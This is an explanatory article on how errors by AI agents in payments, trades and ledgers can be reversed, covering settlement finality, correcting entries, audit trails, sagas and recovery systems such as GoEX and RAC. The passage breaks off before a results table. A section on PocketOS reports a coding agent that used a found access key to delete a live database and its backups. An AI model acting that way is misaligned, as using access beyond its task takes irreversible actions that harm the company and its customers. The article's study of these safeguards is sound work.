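# Reversing errors that AI agents make in live payments, trades and accounts

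## How an error takes effect when an AI system advises and when it executes

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it) works through multi-step tasks by operating other programs. Companies use agents to read invoices, post entries in their accounts, prepare and send payments, and place trades. Agents make mistakes in this work, and how hard a mistake is to fix depends mostly on how far it has gone through the process. A wrong figure in a draft is easy to correct, but a wrong payment may already be in another company's bank account.

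A language model only produces text, so it acts on other systems through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. When a step requires a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as one to create a payment to a given payee for a given amount on a given date. Ordinary software carries out the request in the bank's or the accounting system's interface and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out the next step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for systems of this kind, whose steps leave observable effects such as a written file or a sent message. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes the change in payments as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Instead of starting each payment,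 a person can set an objective and some limits and let software start the payments.

An advisory system's output changes nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an executing system posts the entry, sends the payment or places the order itself. The same model can do either, depending on its tools and permissions. BILL, a finance platform for small businesses, sells an advisory feature. The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* describes how the software compares each invoice with the supplier's billing history and flags odd ones at the approval stage, before anyone schedules a payment. In the same release, BILL let customers control how much the AI does on their behalf, so in some products a setting determines whether the system advises or executes.

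### One invoice, two payments

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $48,000 for parts. The supplier sends invoice 7731, then sends it again four days later as 7731-A. The manufacturer's accounting system treats the second copy as a new bill.

Duplicate payments were already an ordinary accident before AI. CFO's *Metric of the Month* (2020) reported survey figures from the benchmarking body APQC showing that duplicate or erroneous payments made up 0.8% of all payments at the best-performing companies and 2% at the worst. Trustmi (2026), which sells software to catch such errors and so has an interest in finding them, reviewed a year of one global company's records and identified 59 probable duplicate payments. In 61% of them, the two invoice numbers differed, often by an added letter or a change of format. Eight in ten had passed through the standard matching of invoices to purchase orders.

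An advisory agent in the accounts department drafts a recommendation to pay both invoices. The error exists only in the draft, and a clerk who spots it can delete the line without the supplier ever hearing of it. If the agent can execute payments, it calls the payment tool twice and sends $96,000 to the supplier's bank.

The commit point separates the two cases. It is the moment after which an action has effects outside the system that took it. The idea comes from database design. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) described a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. Until a transaction commits, the system can abort it and restore the old values. Afterwards, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone runs another transaction that pays the difference. Gray also distinguished "real" actions,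 such as a cash machine paying out notes, which no program can undo.

When the agent only advises, the commit point comes when the clerk releases the payment, perhaps a day after the agent's mistake. If the agent executes the payment itself, the same mistake takes effect at its own tool call, perhaps a second after it is made. The clerk, the one person who might have noticed that 7731 and 7731-A were the same bill, no longer sees the payment before it goes out.

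### From instruction to settlement

A payment passes through several stages after the tool call. CPMI, a committee of central banks, gives their usual names in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*.

- **Instruction.** The payer sends a payment order, here the agent's request to pay $48,000.
- **Authorisation.** The payer, or someone acting for it, consents to the transaction.
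- **Clearing.** The institutions involved transmit the order, reconcile it and sometimes confirm it. They may also net it against other orders, so that only the difference has to move.
- **Settlement.** The transfer discharges the obligation.
- **Recording.** Each party enters the result in its own books. In practice this often happens in pieces along the way, and a company may record a payment before its bank has done anything.

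Settlement is provisional while one of the parties still has a right to revoke the transfer. That right ends at settlement finality. CPMI defines final settlement as irrevocable and unconditional, and as "a legally defined moment". Law and the payment system's rules set that moment, which can fall well after the commit point. Between the two, the company may still be able to stop an order it has already sent. The length of this period depends on the payment rail, the system that carries the payment.

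Designers of financial systems want settlement to be final. In its *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), the Reserve Bank of Australia asked central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to provide "clear and certain" final settlement by the end of the intended day. Finality makes an agent's error hard to undo, but it also makes the system usable for everyone else, because a payee could not safely spend money that might be taken back the next week.

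Davidovic and Tourpe propose limiting the model's judgement to forming an intent. Fixed rules then govern authorisation, and the settlement system executes whatever passes them without reinterpreting it. This design stops an agent that exceeds its mandate, the recorded authority that sets how much it may spend, on what and until when. It does little to stop the second $48,000 payment, which is within the limit and goes to an approved supplier against an invoice on file. Unless someone has written a rule that matches 7731-A to 7731, the mistaken payment passes every check and the settlement system executes it.

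### Three accounts of the same money

A company keeps a ledger of what it has and owes, and its bank keeps a separate one. Legal ownership of the money is distinct from both records, because a bank deposit is a liability of the bank. The depositor holds a claim on the bank, and a payment replaces one party's claim with another's.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law enacted by the states, governs many transfers between banks. The payer has paid when the payee's bank accepts the payment order, according to the official comment in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*. The statute, as published by the South Carolina Legislature, then requires that bank to pay the payee the amount. The table shows what happens to the second $48,000 under those rules.

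| Moment | Company's ledger | Ledger of the company's bank | Position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts the payment; the order waits in a queue | Cash down $48,000 | No change | The company still has its full claim on its bank |
| Company's bank debits the account and sends the order on | Cash down $48,000 | Deposit down $48,000 | The supplier has not received payment; if the transfer fails, the company does not have to bear the amount |
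| Supplier's bank accepts the order | Cash down $48,000 | Deposit down $48,000 | The supplier has a claim on its own bank |
| Company reverses its own entry | Cash back up | Deposit still down $48,000 | The supplier's claim is unchanged |

The last row is the most important. A reversing entry cancels an earlier journal entry by swapping its debits and credits, and an agent with access to the ledger can post one instantly. The entry changes the company's books but does not move the deposit.

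More awkwardly, the two ledgers may agree while the error remains. After both payments, the company's books show two bills and two payments of $48,000 each, and the bank's records show the same two debits. Reconciliation, the procedure for checking that two sets of records match, finds no discrepancy. The error shows only in the payments' legal effect. Under New York's version of the law, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 4-A-406* reproduces, a bank transfer discharges a debt to the same extent as payment in money would, with some exceptions. The first transfer discharged the debt for the parts, so the second had no debt left to discharge.

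### Restoration, compensation and irreversible loss

Exact restoration returns everything affected to its earlier state. For example, if an agent changes the date of a payment that is still in the company's own queue, it can change the date back. If nobody has relied on the new date, the error has no lasting consequences.

Compensation offsets the error with a new transaction and leaves the original in place. If the supplier refunds the second $48,000, the company gets its money back, but it has gone some weeks without the cash, and both parties' bank statements show an extra transfer in each direction. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a booked ticket that the buyer cancels for a fee.

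An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. For example, an agent's $48,000 payment to a fraudster becomes irreversible once the fraudster empties the account.

Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible without qualification, which seems too blunt. Once a transfer is final, the sender loses the right to revoke it, but the recipient can still send the money back in a new payment, and a supplier that hopes for more orders has a reason to do so. CFO warned, however, that vendors may not return such money promptly unless someone asks, and that some will not cooperate readily. So how a payment should be classed depends on who received it as well as on how it was sent.

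For exact restoration there is a stricter test. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint of November 2026 that sorts agents' actions into five levels of reversibility, state three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

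The duplicate payment meets the first condition because everyone knows what the balances were. It fails the second because the company cannot debit the supplier's account by itself, and it fails the third as soon as the supplier's bank accepts the order. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may satisfy the first condition and neither of the others. Companies therefore cannot rely on good logging alone to reverse an error. An audit trail, the protected record of who or what did what and on whose authority, helps people find and prove an error, but it does not recover the money.

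A change is harder to reverse once an outsider has acted on it, a problem database researchers met decades ago. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that restoring the values a transaction changed is not enough once a second transaction has read them, because the second must then be undone too, and so must any that relied on it. A committed transaction cannot be aborted, so this process eventually reaches a transaction it cannot undo. If the supplier has used the stray $48,000 to pay its staff, reversing payments one at a time cannot restore everything to how it was the previous Tuesday.

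Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's working context, which a developer can always restore to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which can be only partly restored. If a developer restores the agent to a checkpoint from before it paid a supplier, the agent has no record of the payment, but the supplier still has the money.

### Where advising and executing run together

The distinction so far assumes that the person in the advisory case reads the advice. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reported in August 2026 that a payment agent from Coupa, a maker of purchasing software, had run 14 batches in five weeks, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, and that a human or a separate system had to approve the release before any money moved. Coupa (2026) wrote in its announcement that the agent "autonomously ran" the batches, but did not mention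 the release step. Both descriptions can be true. An average batch held about 171 payments and $1.4 million, so an approver who gave each payment ten seconds would need nearly half an hour per batch. An approver who checks only the total approves all 171 payments without examining any of them, and if a separate system does the approving, there may be no person reading the advice.

People approve AI suggestions in bulk even when they know the risk. For their own study, Waghmare and Sufi needed a human check on ratings of how reversible various software tools are. Sufi supplied 148 ratings, but 139 of them were an AI system's suggestions that he approved in batches. They disclose this and don't count the result as independent agreement. They also report that some of the suggestions were wrong, including one that overlooked a tool's option to name an output file.

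Finance departments seem to feel the same strain, though the evidence is weak. In PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives, only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. That figure excludes anyone who agreed less strongly, and PYMNTS ran the survey with Bottomline, a payments software company. Approving a payment without reading it still puts a name on record, which may matter later in a dispute over who bears the loss. But it does nothing to catch 7731-A, so the system is in practice an executing one, even though a person formally approves each payment.

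Advice can also do irreversible damage without any such shortcut. An advisory system gives a person one chance to stop an error, but the loss is no smaller if they miss it. A clerk who reads the draft, believes it and pays both invoices sends the supplier the same $48,000 that the executing agent would have sent, and the money is just as hard to recover. Bad advice can also cause a loss without any transaction. If an assistant wrongly recommends holding an option past its expiry date, the right to exercise it lapses and there is no trade to reverse.

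Four views compete on how to handle errors that get past this point:

- Companies should let agents act and correct the errors afterwards, with new entries in the books and compensating transactions outside them.
- A person should approve each payment before the money moves.
- An agent's freedom to act alone should depend, action by action, on how far someone could undo the result.
- Some errors will always get through, so refunds, insurance and liability rules should settle who pays for them.

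These views differ on three questions of fact: whether settled payments are usually recovered, whether anyone can cancel a trade once it has executed, and how often agents err and how soon somebody notices. Correcting errors afterwards looks easy if the money is usually recovered but reckless if it is not. Requiring a person to check every payment is a heavy burden if errors are rare and quickly found.

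## The case that errors in the books can be corrected after posting

Correcting errors afterwards works best inside a company's own books. Clerks misposted entries long before computers, and bookkeepers developed routine ways to correct the mistakes. An accounts department can fix an AI agent's wrong entry the same way it fixes a clerk's.

Errors can be corrected after posting because of how a ledger records transactions. Each transaction is a journal entry whose debits and credits must be equal. A debit increases an asset or an expense, and a credit increases a liability or income. An account's balance is the sum of all the entries posted to it. In an append-only ledger, nobody edits or deletes a posted entry, so the only way to change a balance is to add another entry. A mistaken entry therefore leaves the correct entries intact, and a further entry can cancel its effect on the balance.

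### A misclassified purchase

Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads a $12,000 invoice for a milling machine and posts it as repairs. Repairs are an expense, so the whole cost comes off this month's profit. But a machine is an asset, so the company should spread its cost over the years it uses the machine. An accountant who spots the mistake corrects it by posting two more entries.

| Entry | Debit | Credit |
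|---|---|---|
| Original (wrong) | Repairs $12,000 | Accounts payable $12,000 |
| Reversing | Accounts payable $12,000 | Repairs $12,000 |
| Correct | Equipment $12,000 | Accounts payable $12,000 |

Accounts payable is what the company owes its suppliers. After the three entries, the repairs account is back to its earlier balance, equipment is up by $12,000, and the company still owes the supplier $12,000. If three months have passed, the accountant must also post the missed depreciation on the machine, which is $600 if the machine has a five-year life. Strictly, this is compensation and not exact restoration, because the wrong entry stays in the history. But every balance ends up right, and nobody outside the company has to do anything.

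Someone still has to find a mistake before it can be corrected. Accounting software can refuse an entry whose debits and credits differ, but a misclassified purchase still balances. *How Well Do LLMs Know Double-Entry Accounting?* describes a small test by Modern Treasury, which sells ledger software. One of its engineers had models set up accounts and post transactions for a digital wallet and a payroll business, then graded the results by hand. In 12 runs with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5, the debits matched the credits 11 times, but the entries were right only 10 times. In one payroll run, Opus 4.5 produced balanced entries that treated a liability as money owed to the business. Twelve runs are too few to establish an error rate, and the models' makers have since replaced them, but the test shows that a wrong entry can pass the arithmetic check.

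Reconciliation catches more errors when it compares the books with a separately made record. A count of the machines on the factory floor would reveal a machine missing from the equipment account. A supplier's monthly statement can expose a duplicate payment that the bank's records do not, since the supplier may show one invoice and two receipts. Each comparison finds only errors that make the two records disagree, so a company needs several.

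If these checks work, there is little reason to have a person approve every entry. Suppose an agent posts 10,000 entries a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Accountants would then correct 100 entries a month instead of approving 10,000, and most corrections take a few minutes.

That arithmetic makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because its errors may not be scattered at random. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adapts a widely used framework for financial controls to this kind of software. A summary of the guidance by UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo, includes the warning that automation scales errors as readily as quality. An agent that records one machine as a repair will probably do the same with the next 50. Repeated errors like these do more damage while they go unnoticed, but they are easier to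 correct, since one search can find all the entries and one batch can reverse them.

### Why reversing the $48,000 entry is wrong

A reversing entry also seems suited to the duplicate payment from invoice 7731-A. The agent recorded the second payment by debiting accounts payable and crediting cash, so the reversal debits cash and credits accounts payable. The table shows the result, measured from the balances before the supplier's first bill.

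| Position | Parts | Owed to supplier | Owed by supplier | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two bills and two payments | $96,000 | $0 | $0 | −$96,000 |
| After reversing the second payment entry | $96,000 | $48,000 | $0 | −$48,000 |
| After the right correction | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 | −$96,000 |

The reversal makes the books worse. They now show $48,000 in cash that the bank does not hold. They also list bill 7731-A as unpaid, so an agent that works through unpaid bills could pay it a third time. The next bank reconciliation would at least reveal the missing cash.

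The right correction takes two entries and leaves cash alone, because the cash really has gone:

1. Cancel the bill that should never have existed, by debiting accounts payable and crediting parts. Accounts payable now shows that the company has paid the supplier $48,000 too much.
2. Record that overpayment as a claim, by debiting a receivable from the supplier and crediting accounts payable.

The supplier determines what happens to the receivable. If it sends a refund, the company debits cash and credits the receivable. If it deducts the amount from its next invoice, the company debits accounts payable instead. If it refuses or goes bankrupt, the company debits a loss. The bookkeeping is equally simple and accurate in each case, but in the last one the company has still lost $48,000. The case for correcting ledger errors after posting therefore doesn't extend to payments.

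### Correcting entries compared with restoring a backup

Posting a correction to a ledger usually does less harm than restoring a backup from before the error, as software engineers often do with bad data.

Suppose the repairs account stood at $30,000 on Monday morning. The agent then wrongly added $12,000 for the machine, and by Thursday staff had added $5,000 of genuine repairs. The balance is now $47,000 but should be $35,000. A reversing entry subtracts the $12,000 and leaves the correct balance. Restoring Monday morning's backup would return the account to $30,000 and lose the genuine repairs. In general, if *B* is the balance before the error, *e* the error and *L* the total of the legitimate entries since, restoring the backup gives *B*, while a reversing entry gives *B* + *e* + *L* − *e* = *B* + *L*.

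The restoration would also remove everything else posted since Monday in every account, including records of payments the bank has already made. The bills those payments covered would look unpaid again, and the company could pay them twice.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on files and small databases. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased that person's work in all eight tests. A merging procedure removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in different paragraphs, but it left the file unchanged if both edits changed the same line. In the database tests, the researchers restored an old value only if nobody had changed that row since the agent did.

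They did not test an accounting ledger, where errors are easier to reverse. An edit to a file replaces what was there, but a journal entry is added to the account's total. An accountant can therefore take the $12,000 out of repairs no matter how many later entries have been posted to that account.

A reversing entry does not correct figures already calculated from the wrong balance. If the payroll system based a manager's bonus on that month's profit, someone has to trace the bonus and correct it separately.

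A backup is the right remedy when the ledger is damaged or missing, because the company has nowhere to post a correction. It restores the last good copy and re-enters later transactions from invoices, bank statements and other outside records.

### What an agent's audit trail must hold

To reverse an entry and find others like it, the company has to know what the agent did. *Audit Trail*, an article in the journal of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, describes an ordinary audit trail as a chronological record of who changed the data, when, and which fields they changed. That record may be enough when a clerk made the entry, because an auditor can ask the clerk what happened. A model may treat the same invoice differently if it is run again later, so the company has to keep evidence from when the entry was made.

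COSO's guidance deals with this under logging. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* lists the model and its version, the prompts, the main inputs and outputs, and any approvals. Frazier & Deeter's *COSO Releases Guidance on Generative AI* adds configuration settings, data sources and source references. An agent that posts entries also needs a record of its tool calls. For the milling machine, the trail would contain:

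- the invoice as the agent received it, with the purchase order and anything else it read
- the model version, prompt and settings in force at the time
- the exact request to post $12,000 to repairs, and the accounting system's response
- the authority for the posting, such as a mandate to post purchases under $20,000, and the name of anyone who approved it
- links from the entry to the invoice, and from each correction to the entry it corrects

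With this information, an accountant can tell whether the invoice was misleading or the agent misread a clear one. If the agent misread it, the accountant can search for every entry the same model version posted under the same prompt. COSO also wants companies to keep version histories and rollback plans for prompts, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on applying internal controls to AI*. Restoring an older prompt may stop new errors, but it doesn't change entries the agent has already posted.

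The software that executes the tool calls should write the audit trail, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. Otherwise, the mistake that corrupts an entry could also corrupt the evidence.

### What the law requires of the records

Section 13(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act, set out in the SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions*, requires companies with registered securities to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail". They must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorisation. Another law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year.

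The wording of section 13(b) leaves room for posting entries first and correcting them later. General authorisation is enough, so a person need not approve each entry, and controls need only provide reasonable assurance. The text on FindLaw limits criminal liability under these provisions to people who knowingly falsify books or knowingly circumvent or fail to implement controls, which does not cover an honest error that the company finds and corrects. But a company that cannot produce the agent's mandate will struggle to show that its entries were authorised.

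Brokers face more specific rules. Until 2023 they had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains the alternative they now have, which is to use a system that allows changes but keeps a complete time-stamped trail of them and can recreate the original record. The trail must identify the individual who made each change "if applicable". That wording fits agents badly, and if several agents share one login, the trail may identify only the login. A broker would therefore do well to record which agent acted and under what authority.

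India applies an audit-trail rule to companies generally. According to Webtel's *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, a company that keeps its books in accounting software must use software that records a trail of every transaction and logs each change with its date, and must ensure that nobody can disable the trail. The rule covers financial years starting on or after 1 April 2023. KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) adds that auditors must comment on the feature in their reports, which KPMG considers unusual by international standards.

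None of these provisions mentions model versions or prompts. A company could satisfy the Indian rule with a log showing that a system account posted $12,000 to repairs at 10:42, and still not know why the entry was made.

### Where correction stops working

Correcting entries work best while the figures are still private and provisional. Companies usually close their books each month, and the software then rejects new entries dated in that month. If the agent expenses the machine in March and the accountant finds out in May, the correction goes into May. March's profit stays about $12,000 too low in the monthly reports and May's is too high by about the same amount, but the total for the year is right.

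Published annual accounts are harder to fix. IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) applies to companies that report under international standards. A company that discovers an error during the year must correct it before approving that year's accounts for issue. If a material error comes to light later, the company restates the earlier year's figures in its next accounts as though the error had never occurred. It also discloses the nature and size of the error and keeps the correction out of the current year's profit.

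Wrongly expensing one $12,000 machine would rarely be material, but an agent can repeat the mistake. If it expensed 400 such machines, all bought at the start of the year, it would charge $4.8 million to repairs instead of $960,000 to depreciation, and the year's reported pre-tax profit would be $3.84 million too low.

IAS 8 also distinguishes errors from estimates that turn out to be wrong. If the agent sensibly assumed a five-year life and the machine now looks likely to last eight, the company changes the depreciation from then on and leaves past years alone. A prior-period error involves failing to use, or misusing, reliable information that was available when the company approved the accounts and that it could reasonably have obtained. The accountant therefore needs to know what information existed at the time, and IAS 8 forbids the use of hindsight. Restatement is sometimes impracticable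 under the standard, for example because the company never collected the necessary data and cannot recreate it. It may also be impracticable if the company has discarded its agent's inputs.

Restating the accounts does not amend a tax return. IAS 8 refers the tax effects of a correction to IAS 12, the accounting standard for how they appear in the accounts. The company has to deal with the tax authority separately to correct the return. If it deducted the full cost of machines that tax law required it to spread over several years, it may owe more tax for the earlier year, possibly with interest.

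A restatement also doesn't undo what other people did because of the wrong figures. A bank might have raised the interest rate on a loan because reported profit was $3.84 million too low, and a shareholder might have sold. The bank may agree to lower the rate again, but the shareholder has no claim on the person who bought the shares at the lower price.

Some entries also trigger events outside the ledger. In many accounting systems, an approved bill goes automatically into the next payment run, so an agent with permission only to post bills can cause a payment without calling a payment tool. If the agent posts bill 7731-A on Tuesday and the run is on Friday, a correction on Thursday prevents the payment, but by the following Monday the company has to ask for a refund. Setting a longer gap between posting and payment therefore leaves more time for a simple correction.

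### When the records and the backups go together

All of these corrections depend on the records still existing. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, the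 backups stored in the same volume.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could reach was three months old. Crane restored it, but three months of reservations and new customers were missing. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

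Railway recovered the original data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April reporting this, and describes the recovery as "apparently" complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says without qualification that the customer was "back up with all their data". He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't specify which copy its engineers used. PocketOS could not have known over the weekend that the loss was temporary, and it had no way of recovering the data itself. Any bookings that the rental firms had rebuilt by hand in the meantime would still have needed merging with the recovered copy.

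Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply, which listed the safety rules it had broken. He treated the reply as a confession, but a model generated it after the event, so an investigator should give it less weight than the logged command, which identified the exact volume.

PocketOS lost a booking system, but a company could lose its ledger the same way if its agent's credentials allow it to delete both the live records and every copy. India's rule requires a daily backup of the books on servers in India, which would limit the loss to about a day of records if the backup survived. As quoted by Webtel, the rule does not require the backup to be protected from whoever can delete the original. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The delay helps if someone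 notices the deletion within two days, but a backup that the agent has no permission to delete would still be available after that.

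## The case for letting agents act and compensating for errors afterwards

A company can back up its own database but not its supplier's bank account, so when an agent makes an error outside the company's systems, the company can only compensate for it. People who favour letting agents act first think compensation is usually good enough. If a compensating transaction is ready for each action, a person can let the agent work, look at the results and undo whatever went wrong. They expect this to take less effort than approving every step.

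### Sagas

The method comes from databases. An ordinary transaction locks the records it uses while it runs, so a long one can delay many shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database then guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did. This is weaker than the guarantee for an ordinary transaction, which either takes effect in full or leaves no trace.

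*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) labels the steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and the compensation for each step Tᵢ Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. It doesn't compensate for Tⱼ itself, because each step is its own transaction and a failed one leaves no changes to undo. It never needs Cₙ, because the saga is over once the last step succeeds. The compensations run in reverse because later steps often build on earlier ones. If a company deleted a bill before cancelling its payment, it would be left with a payment for a bill that no longer exists.

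The drawback of this flexibility is that other people and programs can see each step's result as soon as it commits, while the rest of the saga may still fail. A stricter method, two-phase commit, avoids this by having a coordinator confirm that every system involved can commit before any of them does. Chang and Geng rejected it for agents because it needs more coordination and can leave agents waiting on one another. It would suit supplier payments even less, since a bank is unlikely to hold a ledger transaction open while a customer's agent finishes its other tasks.

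### A supplier payment as a saga

Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles the genuine bill, 7731, in five steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post the bill in the ledger | Reverse the entry | Nobody outside the company |
| 2 | Reserve $48,000 in the cash plan | Release the reservation | Nobody outside the company |
| 3 | **Send $48,000 to the supplier** | **Ask for a refund** | **The supplier's, and perhaps both banks'** |
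| 4 | Email the supplier a payment notice | Email a correction | Nobody's, but the supplier may have acted on the first email |
| 5 | Mark the purchase order as paid | Remove the mark | Nobody outside the company |

Only step 3 lacks a dependable compensation, because the agent can request a refund at any time but cannot make the supplier send one.

Now suppose step 5 fails because the purchasing system is down. A strict saga would compensate for steps 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the company would ask its supplier to return money it really owed, just because it couldn't mark the purchase order. The company can avoid this by making the payment the last step of the saga, so that no later step can fail and trigger a refund request. If posting the bill or reserving the cash fails, the company reverses only its own records. After the payment, the agent can send the email and mark the purchase order as separate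 jobs, and try again if either fails.

Reordering the steps doesn't help with the duplicate bill, 7731-A. A saga runs its compensations when a step fails, but here the agent posts the bill, reserves the cash and sends the second $48,000, and every system reports success. The saga's guarantee doesn't cover a job that finishes but should never have started, so somebody has to notice that the result is wrong and start the compensation separately.

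### Checking results instead of approving steps

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for applying this approach to language models. They proposed that people should judge the results of an agent's actions, which they called "post-facto" validation, instead of checking the proposed actions beforehand. They argued that code and technical requests are hard to read, while their results are often easy to recognise as right or wrong. They conceded that checking the process might be better for some work, such as an audit report.

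Payments offer some support for the view that results are easier to check than actions, since a duplicate such as 7731-A is easier to spot on the supplier's next statement than on the bill itself. But the statement arrives after the company has paid, so checking it is useful only if the company can still correct the error.

GoEX, the software that Patil and colleagues built, has two safeguards. The first is undo. For each action, such as sending a Slack message, the software looks for another that reverses it, such as deleting the message. It first checks a table of known pairs. If the table has no match, it uses a language model to suggest one, then records whether the suggestion worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for a chat message, but one mistake in reversing a $48,000 payment could cost the company the full amount.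 Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can commit the change and later run a reversing operation that a model has written, or it can leave the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. Only the second is guaranteed to work, because nothing has been committed yet. GoEX's most reliable undo is therefore a form of approval before the commit, although seeing the result first is an improvement on reading code.

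The second safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that nobody can undo. GoEX limits what the agent can reach, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. It also withholds login details for services that the user's request doesn't mention. Even this early case for acting first may have made an exception for money. Patil and colleagues suggested that a user might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but might not want a model to have access to their bank account.

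Whether that exception makes sense depends partly on the size of the payments. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one payment, *p* the share of payments that are wrong, *c* the cost of handling a correction, *L* the amount of a wrong payment and *q* the share of the money that the company recovers. If reviewers would catch every error, correcting errors afterwards is cheaper when

*p* × (*c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*) < *r*.

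Suppose reviewing a payment costs $2, one payment in 200 is wrong, and correcting each error costs $100 in staff time. For payments of $500, the company saves money by skipping the review if it recovers more than 40% of what it wrongly pays. For payments of $48,000, it has to recover more than 99.4%. Real reviewers miss some errors, which lowers both thresholds, but the gap between them remains large. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger for many small payments than for a few large ones, unless the company can recover nearly all the money.

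### Automatic compensation in SagaLLM and RAC

Only a small part of research on agents is still about undoing errors. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes in it, and called rollback "the rarest capability".

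SagaLLM is one of the exceptions. Chang and Geng designed it for jobs that several agents share, such as booking a trip. If one agent books a hotel and another then loses the flight, a long conversation may no longer contain the details needed to connect the two bookings. SagaLLM therefore keeps three kinds of record outside the conversation:

- the facts of the job, such as the dates and bookings
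- each operation's inputs, outputs and stated reasons, along with the action that would compensate for it
- which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions

When something fails, the system uses the third record to work out which later operations the failure affects and which compensations to run. Separate agents, each with a small amount of context, check the work at important points, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own mistakes.

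SagaLLM's weakness is that a language model still supplies much of the recovery plan. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM relies on a model to write the code that carries out the plan, find the compensation for each tool and fill in its inputs. A mistake in any of these steps could leave the original error in place or add a new one.

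RAC moves more of the recovery into ordinary software. It sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. Before a tool runs, RAC writes the tool's name and inputs to a permanent log and marks the entry as pending.
2. It runs the tool. If the tool succeeds, RAC adds the result to the log and marks the entry as completed.
3. If the tool fails, RAC uses the error code, and sometimes a language model, to judge whether the problem is temporary. If it is, RAC waits and tries again, with pauses so as not to overload the service.
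4. If the retries fail, RAC asks a language model for an alternative tool call and tries that.
5. If the alternative also fails, RAC rebuilds the order of events from the log and works through it backwards. For each action, it finds the compensating tool, takes the inputs it needs from the original call, such as a booking reference, and runs it.
6. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

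If a compensation fails, RAC reports the error to the user. In the published pseudocode, that report also ends the rollback, so the company might have to compensate for earlier steps by hand. RAC also rolls back the whole job, not just the affected part. In the five-step payment saga, it would ask the supplier to return the payment because of a failed label, as a strict saga would.

Developers can specify which tool compensates for which in the agent's settings or in the tool's own description. If they don't, RAC uses a language model to identify the pairs. Perera and colleagues used the language model this way in most of their tests, so their results include its mistakes.

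On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC, with 97%, 98% and 100%. However, a system also succeeds on this benchmark if it declines a task and leaves no side effects. In telecom, RAC completed 99% of the tasks, compared with only 2% for SagaLLM.

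Perera and colleagues then added three harder tasks involving problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded.

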